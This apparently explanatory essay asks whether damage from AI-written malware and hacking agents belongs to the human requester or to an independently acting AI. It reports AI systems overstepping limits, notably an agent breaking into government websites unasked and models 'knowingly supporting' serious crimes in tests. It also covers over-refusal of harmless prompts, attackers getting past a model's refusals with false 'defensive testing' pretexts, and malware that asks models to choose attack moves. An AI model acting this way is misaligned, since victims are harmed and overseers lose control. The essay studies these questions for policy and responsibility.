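# AI-written malware: tool of its user or independent cause of harm

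## Language models, malware and the two ways of explaining the harm

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers without their owners' consent. AI-written malware is malware whose code was produced by a language model, a program trained on text that produces text, including computer code, in answer to a prompt. People began using language models to help make malware early on. Mercer and Watson (2024), in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, cited reports of hackers who used ChatGPT to improve data-stealing programs and to learn how to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

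When malware written by a language model does damage, one explanation is that a person misused a tool, and another is that something acted that no person was controlling any longer. The choice of explanation affects whom a court should hold responsible, and whether the remedy lies mainly with the people who use language models or with the models themselves.

### From a request for code to an agent

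Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it out by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. Developers first run billions or trillions of examples through a network of connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") whenever the output is wrong. They then refine the model by rewarding outputs that people prefer or, for mathematics and code, outputs that pass an automatic check. Finally, they build a product around the model, with features such as a chat window and a filter meant to block harmful requests.

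When someone asks a trained language model for a program, it produces text that fits the request and the patterns in its training data, which probably include malicious ones. Mercer and Watson list the functions that malware needs, from installing itself to hiding from antivirus software, and note that the training data likely contains examples of each from security blogs, hacker forums and public disclosures. They add that the technology does not inherently distinguish good uses from bad. The same script for deleting every file in a folder can be used to tidy one's own computer or to sabotage someone else's.

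How useful a language model is for writing malware depends partly on the user's skill. In June 2024 Mercer and Watson judged that models could not independently create working malware, and that the quality of the output depended on the expertise of the person writing the prompts. The first judgement is now out of date, but the second has held up better. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the security company Cisco Talos of how attackers use AI, found that some users end up with limited programs they can barely update, while sophisticated ones have built highly effective platforms for breaking into systems.

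Code in a chat window does nothing until someone runs it, but an agent can run code without waiting for a person. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model produces a command, surrounding software ("scaffolding") carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text, from which it produces the next command. The tools may include a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. A person may see only the goal and the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists powerful agents as a risk factor for acute misuse, crises of accountability and loss of control, so the use of agents does not by itself favour either explanation.

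### Malware, viruses and worms

Official definitions of malware often refer to someone's intention. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen definitions. One covers software "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose", and another covers software that an adversary designs and operates to violate a computer's security. Both require someone who means harm, so they would fit poorly if a model ever produced a destructive program that nobody wanted. A third requires only a malicious piece of code that successfully infects a host, though the word "malicious" may also imply intention.

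The word "author" also needs care when malware is AI-written. The model wrote the code, but "author's intent" refers to what the person who requested or released the program wanted it to do and the limits they had in mind.

Viruses and worms are both malware that copies itself. According to NIST's *virus* entry, a virus inserts a copy of itself into another program and cannot run until that program does. IEEE's *Worm* page defines a worm as a program that spreads across networks with no host file and no action by a user. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, instead define a worm as malware that can move from one system to another without the attacker having to compromise each one separately. This includes the early email worms that needed a recipient to open an attachment. Their definition suits a dispute about responsibility better because it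 identifies what the attacker no longer has to do.

A program's payload is the part that does the intended damage. In a file-erasing worm, the payload erases files, while a separate function copies the worm to other machines and so determines whose files are erased. The copying matters most to the dispute. An erasing script that cannot copy itself harms only the machines on which someone runs it, so each new victim requires another human decision. If the script can copy itself, a single decision to release it may lead to thousands of infections on machines that the person never chose.

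Malware can escape its author's control without any AI, even when all of its code works as written. NotPetya, a worm that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, was designed to keep the damage inside that country, but it caused severe harm around the world, at a cost that Halstead and Righetti put at roughly $10 billion. When they write that a worm spreads "autonomously", they mean that it needs no further commands, not that it has judgement or goals. A model acting beyond its instructions is a different event from a worm spreading further than intended, with different evidence for it, and treating the two as one causes much confusion.

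### Three levels of involvement

A model can take part in an attack by writing the code beforehand, by steering the malware while it runs, or by carrying out the attack itself as an agent.

An intrusion on June 3, 2026 shows a model at its most distant from the harm. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), which relays findings by the security company Huntress, reports that the intruder logged in with stolen credentials, put tools in place and ran a script that mapped the network's users and computers. A model had almost certainly written the script, which was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and still contained a placeholder where the server's name should have been. A person carried out the rest of the intrusion without the model.

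It is still hard to tell how common such malware is. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' machines. It concluded that AI changes how attackers write the code but not how the code runs. The count of 12 is only a rough guide. The data from those machines ends in June 2025, and the 12 include programs that merely borrowed an AI product's name or were delivered with AI-themed bait. Seven were versions of one ransomware family, FunkSec, built within six days. The collection may also have missed malware written with a model's help if a careful criminal had removed the signs of it.

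Model-driven malware queries a language model while it runs and lets the model choose its next steps. Researchers at Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that they had for the first time identified malware families using language models during execution. Among them were PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which generated scripts and disguised their own code as they ran. CLOSEDQUORUM followed in September 2026. According to *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026), which draws on Cisco Talos' findings, it sends the same query to four commercial models. Each model returns one option from a fixed menu (steal data, inject code into another program, or secure a lasting foothold on the machine), and the malware carries out the most frequent answer.

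Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos wrote that CLOSEDQUORUM needs no continued commands from a human operator and that "the complete dynamic operation is delegated to the AI". This accurately describes how the attack unfolds, but a person wrote the menu of moves and the rule for breaking ties, and chose passwords and cryptocurrency wallets as the things to steal. The models choose only among moves that serve somebody else's purpose. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a research prototype from August of that year, goes further and has a model plan the attack and write its code on the victim's machine. The paper describes the division of labour in words that either side of the dispute could cite: "while the adversary initiates, the LLM [large language model] autonomously orchestrates".

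An agent-run attack may involve little or no malware, since the agent explores the target and issues the commands. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a lone hacker who used a false pretext to get Google's coding agent to do this and assembled a small network of hijacked computers. At the start of 2026, agents' ability to carry out such attacks seemed limited. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* relayed the view of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI could assist at many steps of an attack but could not reliably execute a long sequence of them alone. That view was based on evidence from before December 2025. In October 2026, *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work* (Charles, 2026) described a Chinese hacker whose agents broke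 into the websites of more than 100 companies with little effort on his part.

### The people involved

Five roles recur in these cases, and one person or company can hold several of them. The requester asks the model for the program or sets the agent its goal. The releaser puts the program onto a machine where it can do harm. The releaser is often the requester, but someone who buys or finds a worm can release it without ever having used a language model. The developer trained the model. The company that runs the model for its users may be the same firm, or it may have built a product on another firm's model, such as the customer-service chatbot described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The victim may or may not be the releaser's intended target.

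Of these parties, only the requester and the company running the model can see the request. The company can refuse it, close the account or pass what it learns to others. Google's researchers describe disabling attackers' accounts and infrastructure and using what they learned to strengthen the company's filters and its model. But TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that CLOSEDQUORUM can continue if one of its four services becomes unavailable, so no single company can halt it by withdrawing access. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, there may be no company in this role. Anyone can run such a model on their own hardware without the developer seeing the requests, and the developer cannot recall it.

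### Misused tool or loss of control

Those who describe the harm as misuse attribute it to the person who wanted the damage done, asked for the malware and ran it. They argue that the model only produced text, which would have done no harm if nobody had run it. The attack would not have happened without the person, who might have bought, copied or written malware if the model had not been available. They apply the same reasoning to an agent that works unattended for hours, because it is pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. The result is still that person's doing, even if many automatic steps separate it from the decision.

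The opposing case starts from the moment of harm, when nobody is choosing the victims and perhaps nobody can stop what is happening. A person's intent to cause some damage does not explain damage they neither wanted nor foresaw, and it explains less as the system makes more of the choices. It explains nothing when no one asked for an attack. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites "without being instructed to do so". In the headline incident, the task was simple data retrieval.

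That headline and the one on Charles' article both use the word "rogue". The agents that broke into 100 companies were doing what their operator had set them to do, while OpenAI's were doing something nobody had requested. If the word covers both, readers can't tell from it whether anyone was in control. Safety researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for a more serious situation than either, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

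### The dismissed employee

An invented case makes it easier to change one fact at a time. A company dismisses an employee who looked after its computers. The employee asks a language model for a worm that will erase the files on the company's network, receives working code, and releases it on a machine still connected to that network. The worm copies itself from computer to computer, erasing files on each, and spreads through a link to a hospital, where it does the same. The employee had no quarrel with the hospital and did not know about the link.

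The first half of the invented case is ordinary. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a former infrastructure engineer in New Jersey was sentenced to 32 months for deleting administrators' accounts, resetting hundreds of passwords and demanding 20 bitcoin to spare the company's servers. Those acts hurt the employer, as the engineer intended, but the hospital makes the invented case difficult.

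In the case as described, the employee asked for a program that would spread as well as erase files, and personally released it without further help from the model. The worm did more than the employee intended, although the model did only what it was asked. If the employee had asked only for a program to erase files on one machine, the model might still have included code for copying it to others, and the employee might have run it without reading it. The damage would then have reached the hospital through a feature that the model added and no one requested. In another variation, the employee uses an agent to write the worm and decides not to release it, but the agent runs the program to check that it works.

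The model might also still be involved when the damage occurs. If the worm queried it from every machine it reached, and the model's answer led the worm across the link to the hospital, the model would have chosen the route, though the employee chose the aim. The company running the model could then refuse the worm's queries, unless the worm used an open-weight model running on the employee's own hardware or on the infected machines.

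## The argument that the model is a tool of the person who asks

The case for calling AI-written malware misuse rests on three premises. The first is that the malware would not exist if nobody had requested it. The second is that the harmful aim comes from the person who makes the request. The third is that whoever supplies the aim and starts the act is its author, while whatever carries it out is an instrument. If all three hold, the dismissed employee erased the company's files in the same sense that an arsonist burns down a house, and the language model was an instrument, like the arsonist's matches.

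Security researchers often describe the model as a tool without setting out the steps of the argument. In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) interviewed Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. Hutchins had tried writing malware with AI and found that it let him do what he already did a little faster, which is how people describe a good tool. Each premise of the argument is true in many cases but open to objection in others.

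### Features nobody asked for

When someone asks for malware and gets it, the request was necessary, but it doesn't explain everything in the program. Hutchins once identified the exact model a state-backed group had used because the group's code was full of emoji, which he said sane developers don't put there. The emoji did no damage, but a model's choices can affect whether malware is caught. Hutchins also found that models default to the most common way of doing something when the user doesn't specify a method, and common methods are the ones antivirus software is most likely to catch.

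A model's default behavior could matter far more than that. If the model adds copying code that the user didn't ask for, as in one version of the employee's case, the hospital loses its files as a result.

A defender of the tool view can answer that tools often do things their users did not ask for. If a chainsaw's brake fails and someone loses a finger, nobody concludes that the saw acted independently. That is right, but the injury results from a defect rather than misuse, so the injured person has reason to hold the manufacturer responsible. An unrequested feature can therefore weaken the link between the harm and the requester without making the model an independent cause. The employee's case is hard because it involves both a defect and malice. The employee meant to hurt somebody and ran the code without reading it.

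The request is also only one of several necessary conditions for the damage. If the employee could not have written a worm, the model was necessary too. But something can be necessary for a result without being responsible for it. Astronomers needed a telescope to discover Neptune, and nobody credits the telescope with the discovery. The argument therefore depends mostly on who chose the goal.

### Who set the aims in real campaigns

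Agents test the tool argument more severely than code written in a chat window does, even if an agent is only a model run in a loop. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and can see what its users ask of them. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an espionage operation and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The agents mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. They relied overwhelmingly on freely available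 security tools rather than custom malware.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and what data to take and keep. Anthropic's announcement of the same title estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. These decisions took little time. In one example from the full report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

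The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures the agents' share of the labour, which is a poor guide to authorship. A printing press does nearly all the work of producing a libel, but it isn't the author. The remaining 10 to 20 percent matters more to the tool argument because it included choosing the victims and what to steal. The agents made choices too, such as which databases looked valuable and which password to try where, but within limits that people had set.

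Outside experts doubted that the agents had done so much alone. In *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the incident looked like "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. Others complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quoted Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who noted that outsiders did not know "how often humans had to intervene", and the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who found no technical traces in the report that defenders could use. Anthropic replied that it had shared such traces privately. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported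 that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded much of this argument to CyberScoop. People had built the framework that ran the agents, which was the hardest part of the system, and after listing a target's systems the agent waited for a person to review the list before continuing. Klein thought the work would have taken a team of about ten without the model, "but you still need a human operator". The model also reported stolen credentials that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. The group's schedule looks human too, since it worked mostly from nine to six and took weekends off.

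Readers can reasonably doubt a company's account of how powerful its own product is. On the question of authorship, most of these doubts support calling the agents tools, because the word fits better the less they did alone.

The agents had more freedom in some of the cases that the company published the following year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it selected as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Anthropic tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, in terms of speed, scale and depth. The cases give a sense of each:

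- One criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.
- A lone French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations in and around European politics and got inside at least 14.
- A Russian espionage group spent several days taking apart the stolen software of a drone's vision system and recovered details of an unannounced product.

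There is no control group, so an estimate of uplift depends on a guess about what the same people would have managed without AI.

The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the workflow. A group in China had thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule without human involvement. Even so, Anthropic found that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to target and how to make money from the results. A highly automated attack can therefore still serve a purpose that a person chose. Anthropic also treats autonomy and harm as "separate axes", because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

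The people in these cases sometimes delegated decisions as well as labour. Anthropic uses the term "vibe hacking" for operations in which someone gives an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and leaves it to work out the rest. Very often the operator may not understand the systems under attack. Someone who asks for "anything valuable" has chosen to steal but has not chosen to take, say, strangers' medical records.

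The tool argument can still hold when the model fills in the details of a request, as long as the outline is itself harmful. Someone who orders a burglary is responsible for which drawers the burglar opens. The argument is weaker when the request is innocent. Suppose someone tells an agent to earn as much money as it can by Friday, and the agent extorts a hospital. The person made the request and set the goal, but did not supply the harmful part of the aim.

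A threat report is unlikely to contain a case in which an agent did damage that nobody wanted. Anthropic's investigators look for people trying to use Claude maliciously, so the operations they find involve a malicious person. Their findings are good evidence that people use agents as instruments, but they provide almost no evidence of how often agents do unwanted damage.

### Between a compiler and a hired programmer

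Carrying out someone else's aim does not make a person a mere instrument. A programmer who knowingly writes a worm for a client is an accomplice, even though the client wanted the damage, paid for the code and released it. A compiler, which translates human-written code into instructions a processor can run, is only a tool, even when it compiles malware. The programmer and the compiler both turn a description of what someone wants into working software, and a language model resembles each in some ways.

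A compiler and a hired programmer differ in how much the requester must contribute. A compiler does not help design a worm, so its user must be able to write one. A hired programmer may need only a one-sentence request and a fee. In April 2026, Hutchins' experience put models closer to the compiler. When he approached a model as a novice would, the malware tended not to work, and his own expert use produced no new techniques. By September, Anthropic was reporting that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which puts models closer to the programmer.

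The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Hutchins asked whether a novice could get working malware out of a model. Anthropic's cases involve agents that run commands, read the results and try again, often for people who already knew something about hacking. But it is clear enough that the requester needs to specify less and less.

The programmer's knowledge of a crime matters more than their contribution to it. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a US bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any information on bomb-making over the internet, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

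A hired programmer is likewise an accomplice only if he knows what the work is for, and someone who has been deceived doesn't know. If a thief tricks a locksmith into opening a stranger's front door, only the thief is a burglar. The Chinese group's operators similarly told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that the intrusions were defensive tests. So even someone who thinks of Claude as a kind of contractor should attribute that campaign to the people who ran it.

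Deception does not explain every case. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had given small amounts of help with chemical weapons development and other serious crimes in tests where they operated a computer. The Axios article *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quoted the company's description of the models as "knowingly supporting" these efforts.

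That adverb has some basis. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, identified a pattern in models' internal activity that represents how harmful an instruction is. Artificially strengthening this pattern made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. A model can therefore "know" that a request is harmful in the limited sense that the information is present inside it and affects what it does. We also expect an accomplice to have been able to act on that knowledge by walking away.

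The comparison also shows that the tool argument assumes only one party is responsible for an act. A client who hires a willing programmer is no less guilty for having had help. Likewise, if a model turned out to be a full accomplice, the employee who asked it for a worm would still have used it to do deliberate harm. "Misuse" would still be a fair description, though perhaps an incomplete one.

### Refusal as a choice or a safety catch

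Unlike a hammer, a language model can refuse a job. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian propaganda effort in the Central African Republic whose operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused. If a human employee had done the same, most people would have called it an act of conscience, and would have blamed the employee for the jobs they accepted.

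Defenders of the tool view reply that a model's refusal is like the safety catch on a gun, because the developer built it in. Developers do decide where the limits lie. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, explains that Anthropic set looser limits on biological research for its older models, which could not have helped an expert much, and stricter limits for newer ones. In the same story, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worries about companies making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. His worry makes sense only if the companies make those judgments. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes the goal of alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" as opposed to love of humanity. That goal comes close to describing a tool, though "reasonable" leaves plenty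 of room for judgment.

Research on how refusal works mostly supports the safety-catch reading. In the 2025 study of harmfulness, strengthening a different internal pattern made models refuse without changing their assessment of the harm. The researchers add in a summary on the forum LessWrong that a model may refuse an instruction it internally classifies as harmless. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the decision to refuse was separate from moral judgement in the OLMo, Llama and Qwen models, although by a smaller margin in Qwen. According to the paper, this separation alone does not prove that refusal ignores moral content.

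Refusals can also look mechanical. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) describes earlier work in which models refused harmless prompts because of the words in them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found an odder result when it gave models choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. The researchers could not find out why, because the safety filter gives no reason. The experiment did not involve malware and may reveal more about the filter than about the model, but such a filter acts as a safety catch on the model.

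The gun comparison has limits. A developer instilled the model's refusals, but that alone doesn't show that they aren't the model's own, since parents and teachers instil much of a person's conscience. A safety catch also works the same way whatever the shooter intends. A model's response depends on what it has been told about the purpose of a request, so the espionage group had to invent a cover story.

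But a system that responds to purposes should be harder to fool with a change of description. The operator in the Central African Republic also had Claude help score staff on political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a phishing email is just an email. The malice is in the attachment or the linked web page, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Rescorla (2026), in a paper on AI and security policy, also considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. Some practitioners doubt that attackers can misuse models so easily. Dan Tentler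 of the security company Phobos Group, quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can".

On the present evidence, "safety catch" describes refusal better than "choice" does. A refusal that depends on wording, or on the order of two options, is weak evidence of a will that could have decided otherwise. But this conclusion complicates the tool view. If refusal is a component the developer fitted, then that component has failed when a model writes a worm on request, and some of the responsibility passes from the requester to the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this as a moral matter. They argue that developers profit from the good uses of AI and should bear some of the costs of the harmful ones.

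### AI as normal technology

The same two authors give one of the fullest statements of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet and calls it "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They intend this as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation, and they think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

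Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm occurs when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, and that people can intervene at many points along the way. The idea suits malware well, because code written by a model erases files only if it is released, reaches a machine with a weakness and, usually, finds no backup there. In their 2026 essay on government intervention, they note that defenders responded to earlier worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving the way they patched it, rather than by restricting access to computers.

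Their description of AI says that people "should" remain in control of it, advice that no one gives about simple tools such as hammers. The claim is more about how people arrange to use a model than about what a model is, and it would be false of an agent that someone had set up so that no one could stop it. Other critics focus on language. Sinha (2026) wrote *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* after an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face had helped to revive talk of systems escaping human oversight, and argued that the terms people use for AI "misdirect public concern". Those terms can mislead, but the word "tool" can too if people use it before finding out who made which choices.

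By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still believe that the pace of its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. This is little reassurance about malware because, as the essay acknowledges, an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything.

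Their main proposal is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one part of the defence they favour. The word "tool" does not appear in the four theses that summarise their position, and their proposal depends little on whether the model is one. Backups and patches help a hospital withstand a worm whether a criminal requested it or an AI agent produced it unasked.

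The phrase "a tool that we can and should remain in control of" also leaves unclear who "we" are. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The activist's traffic blended in with that of the keys' rightful owners. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents did anything the activist didn't want. Claude was a tool under the activist's control, and the customers paying for the attacks through their stolen keys had no say in what it did.

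## What it would mean for a model to cause harm independently

Calling Claude the activist's tool leaves open how much it did without supervision. People who say that an AI system caused harm "independently" may mean that it carried on without further human input, that it chose the means to an end somebody gave it, that it chose the end itself, or that it is an agent that deserves blame for what it did. Reports of "autonomous" attacks usually offer evidence that a system ran unattended, and sometimes that it chose its means, but they seldom offer evidence about who chose the end or whether the system deserves blame.

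### Four senses of the word

Running unattended takes no intelligence. A washing machine does it, and so did NotPetya, which needed no commands after its release.

Choosing the means is a matter of degree. Here, a system "chooses" when several courses are open, nobody has specified which one to take, and its output determines which is taken, whether or not it has an inner life. The models behind CLOSEDQUORUM choose from a short, fixed list. The agents in the Chinese espionage campaign had far more options, for example in which password to try on which machine.

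It is harder to say when a system has chosen an end, because most ends are also means to something else. An agent may set out to find an administrator's password, for example, because it needs the password for its next step. It seems best to count only final aims that serve nothing a person asked for. By that standard, an agent that extorts a hospital because somebody told it to earn money by Friday has chosen only the means, since the person supplied the end. An attack that nobody wanted is therefore weak evidence that the system had aims of its own.

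The dismissed employee's worm can be independent in some senses but not in others. In the version where the worm queries a model from every machine it reaches, it runs unattended and the model chooses the means, including the route to the hospital. The aim is still the employee's, and few people would think that the worm or the model deserved to be punished rather than just deleted.

If the worm had instead begun copying the hospital's research to an address that served none of the employee's purposes, there would be some reason to say it had a goal of its own. That alone wouldn't make it blameworthy, just as a fox that raids a henhouse pursues its own goal but isn't guilty of theft.

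### From text to action

A language model that only returns text cannot cause harm independently, because it stops once it has answered the prompt. A working worm in its answer does nothing until a person or another program runs it. Text can also do harm by misleading whoever reads it, but that harm comes through the reader's actions.

A person using a chat window decides whether to run each output, but a person who starts an agent in effect approves a long series of commands without seeing them. Some products pause for approval before certain steps, which restores part of the human decision if someone reads the request.

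What an agent can damage depends on its connections and permissions. If the employee runs an agent on a laptop with no network connection, the worst it can do is wreck the laptop. On a machine inside the company, with an administrator's password, the same agent can erase the company's files. With internet access, it can reach machines that belong to strangers. The model and its first prompt may be identical in all three cases, so how dangerous a model is depends partly on what somebody has connected it to.

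Internet access also lets strangers influence what the agent does, because a web page it reads becomes part of the prompt for its next command. The agent may find passwords or programs that its operator never supplied, so it is hard to list in advance what it will be able to do. Cutting the connection stops the agent's own commands from reaching other machines, but it does not stop a worm the agent has already released, because the worm uses the connections of the machines it infects.

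### Agents that nobody can blame

It is natural to call a model with its tools an agent, but philosophers disagree about how much that word should imply. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set three conditions. An agent responds to its surroundings by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Floridi and Sanders count any agent that can do good or evil as a moral agent, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility.

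Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, illustrates the level of abstraction with a machine made of matchboxes that learns noughts and crosses. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator picks each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes a bead for each move the machine made, and after a draw or a win adds more beads for those moves. Eventually the machine stops losing. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees a player that changes how it plays, so at that level the machine is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the operator's manual sees a fixed procedure for updating the boxes, so at that level the machine isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

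A model asked for malware in a chat window does not meet these criteria, because it does nothing until someone types. The same model running in a loop comes closer to meeting them. An observer who sees only its commands and their results will see it respond to what it finds, continue unprompted, and change tactics after a failure. But an engineer who can read the full prompt will see fixed weights and a lengthening input, much like the beads in the matchboxes.

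If the observer's level is the right one, an agent that wipes a hospital's files is a moral agent and a source of evil, but Floridi doesn't conclude that anyone should blame it. He also counts search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives, as moral agents, although the search is a game to them. The proper response to a harmful artificial agent is to re-engineer it, which is not a punishment. The agent's moral status does not relieve its creator of responsibility.

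One of Floridi's comparisons is less convincing. He thinks engineers may be to their programs as parents are to an adult son. Parents may bear some responsibility for how he turned out, but they don't go to prison if he becomes a serial killer. This works for parents because the son can go to prison himself, but a program can't, so the hospital might be left with nobody to accuse. Writers on AI call this the responsibility gap.

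Critics object that the three conditions are too easy to meet. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that an octopus's tentacles meet them too. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, wants to keep "agent" for systems that things can be "up to", which is closer to how philosophers of action use the word. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects to the choice of level, arguing that if the designer's view reveals a table of rules that the program cannot modify, the program is no moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility. A released model's weights are fixed like such a table, but no designer wrote them or can tell from them what they will produce. A reply in Floridi's book is that if tracing behaviour to a lower level were enough to disqualify an agent, neuroscience might one day disqualify us.

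By contrast, *Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006) argues that computers do not meet all five conditions of a traditional account of action. The account requires an agent with internal mental states, an outward event, a causal link from those states to the event, an effect in the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states, which must include an "intending to act". Two people may have the same beliefs about a third person and the same desire to stop her, yet only one of them picks up a gun. They differ in their intending to act, which comes from the agent's freedom, and Johnson holds that computers lack this kind of intending.

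But Johnson doesn't treat computers as morally neutral, because people design and deploy them for purposes. A landmine that kills a child years after a war behaves automatically, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. Their intentions still explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson says that designer, artifact and user act together, and applies this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants worms in them and learns better techniques. In Johnson's view, the program's learning doesn't change this, since "it learns as it was programmed to learn". If the designer and user can't foresee what the program will do, they are taking a risk.

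Johnson's account is persuasive about the hospital in the case of the employee's worm, because the hospital is in the same position as the child. It fits the developer of the language model less well. Johnson's designers meant to make a mine and a worm-spreading program, whereas the model's developer may have tried to train it to refuse requests for malware. When a model writes the worm, the worm's designer is also an artifact, with a designer and a user of its own. Johnson's account can include them by adding another link to the chain. But the more links there are, the less it helps to hear that everyone acted together, because a victim will want to know who contributed what.

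Johnson's claim that computers can never be moral agents is also stronger than the argument for it, which gives a reason to doubt that machines could qualify but doesn't prove that none ever could. Johnson calls human freedom "somewhat mysterious" and says we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters.

Floridi and Johnson disagree less about the employee's worm than their conclusions suggest. Neither would blame the worm or treat it as a natural event. Johnson worries that calling these systems independent agents hides the people who build and release them. Floridi worries that if we recognise only human agents, we will overlook harms that come from many interacting parts.

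Dennett gives a more testable condition for blame than freedom. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), which he wrote in the 1990s, starts from the criminal law's requirement of a guilty mind. This involves purpose, belief or negligence, but not remorse. The essay argues that the chess computer Deep Blue had rudimentary purposes and beliefs. These were enough for it to deserve the credit for beating Garry Kasparov, because it, and not its designers, found the winning moves. In Dennett's view, moral responsibility requires more, including beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires, and Deep Blue showed little sign of these. The test is harder to apply to language models because they readily produce sentences about their own reasoning.

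### A program that keeps prompting a model

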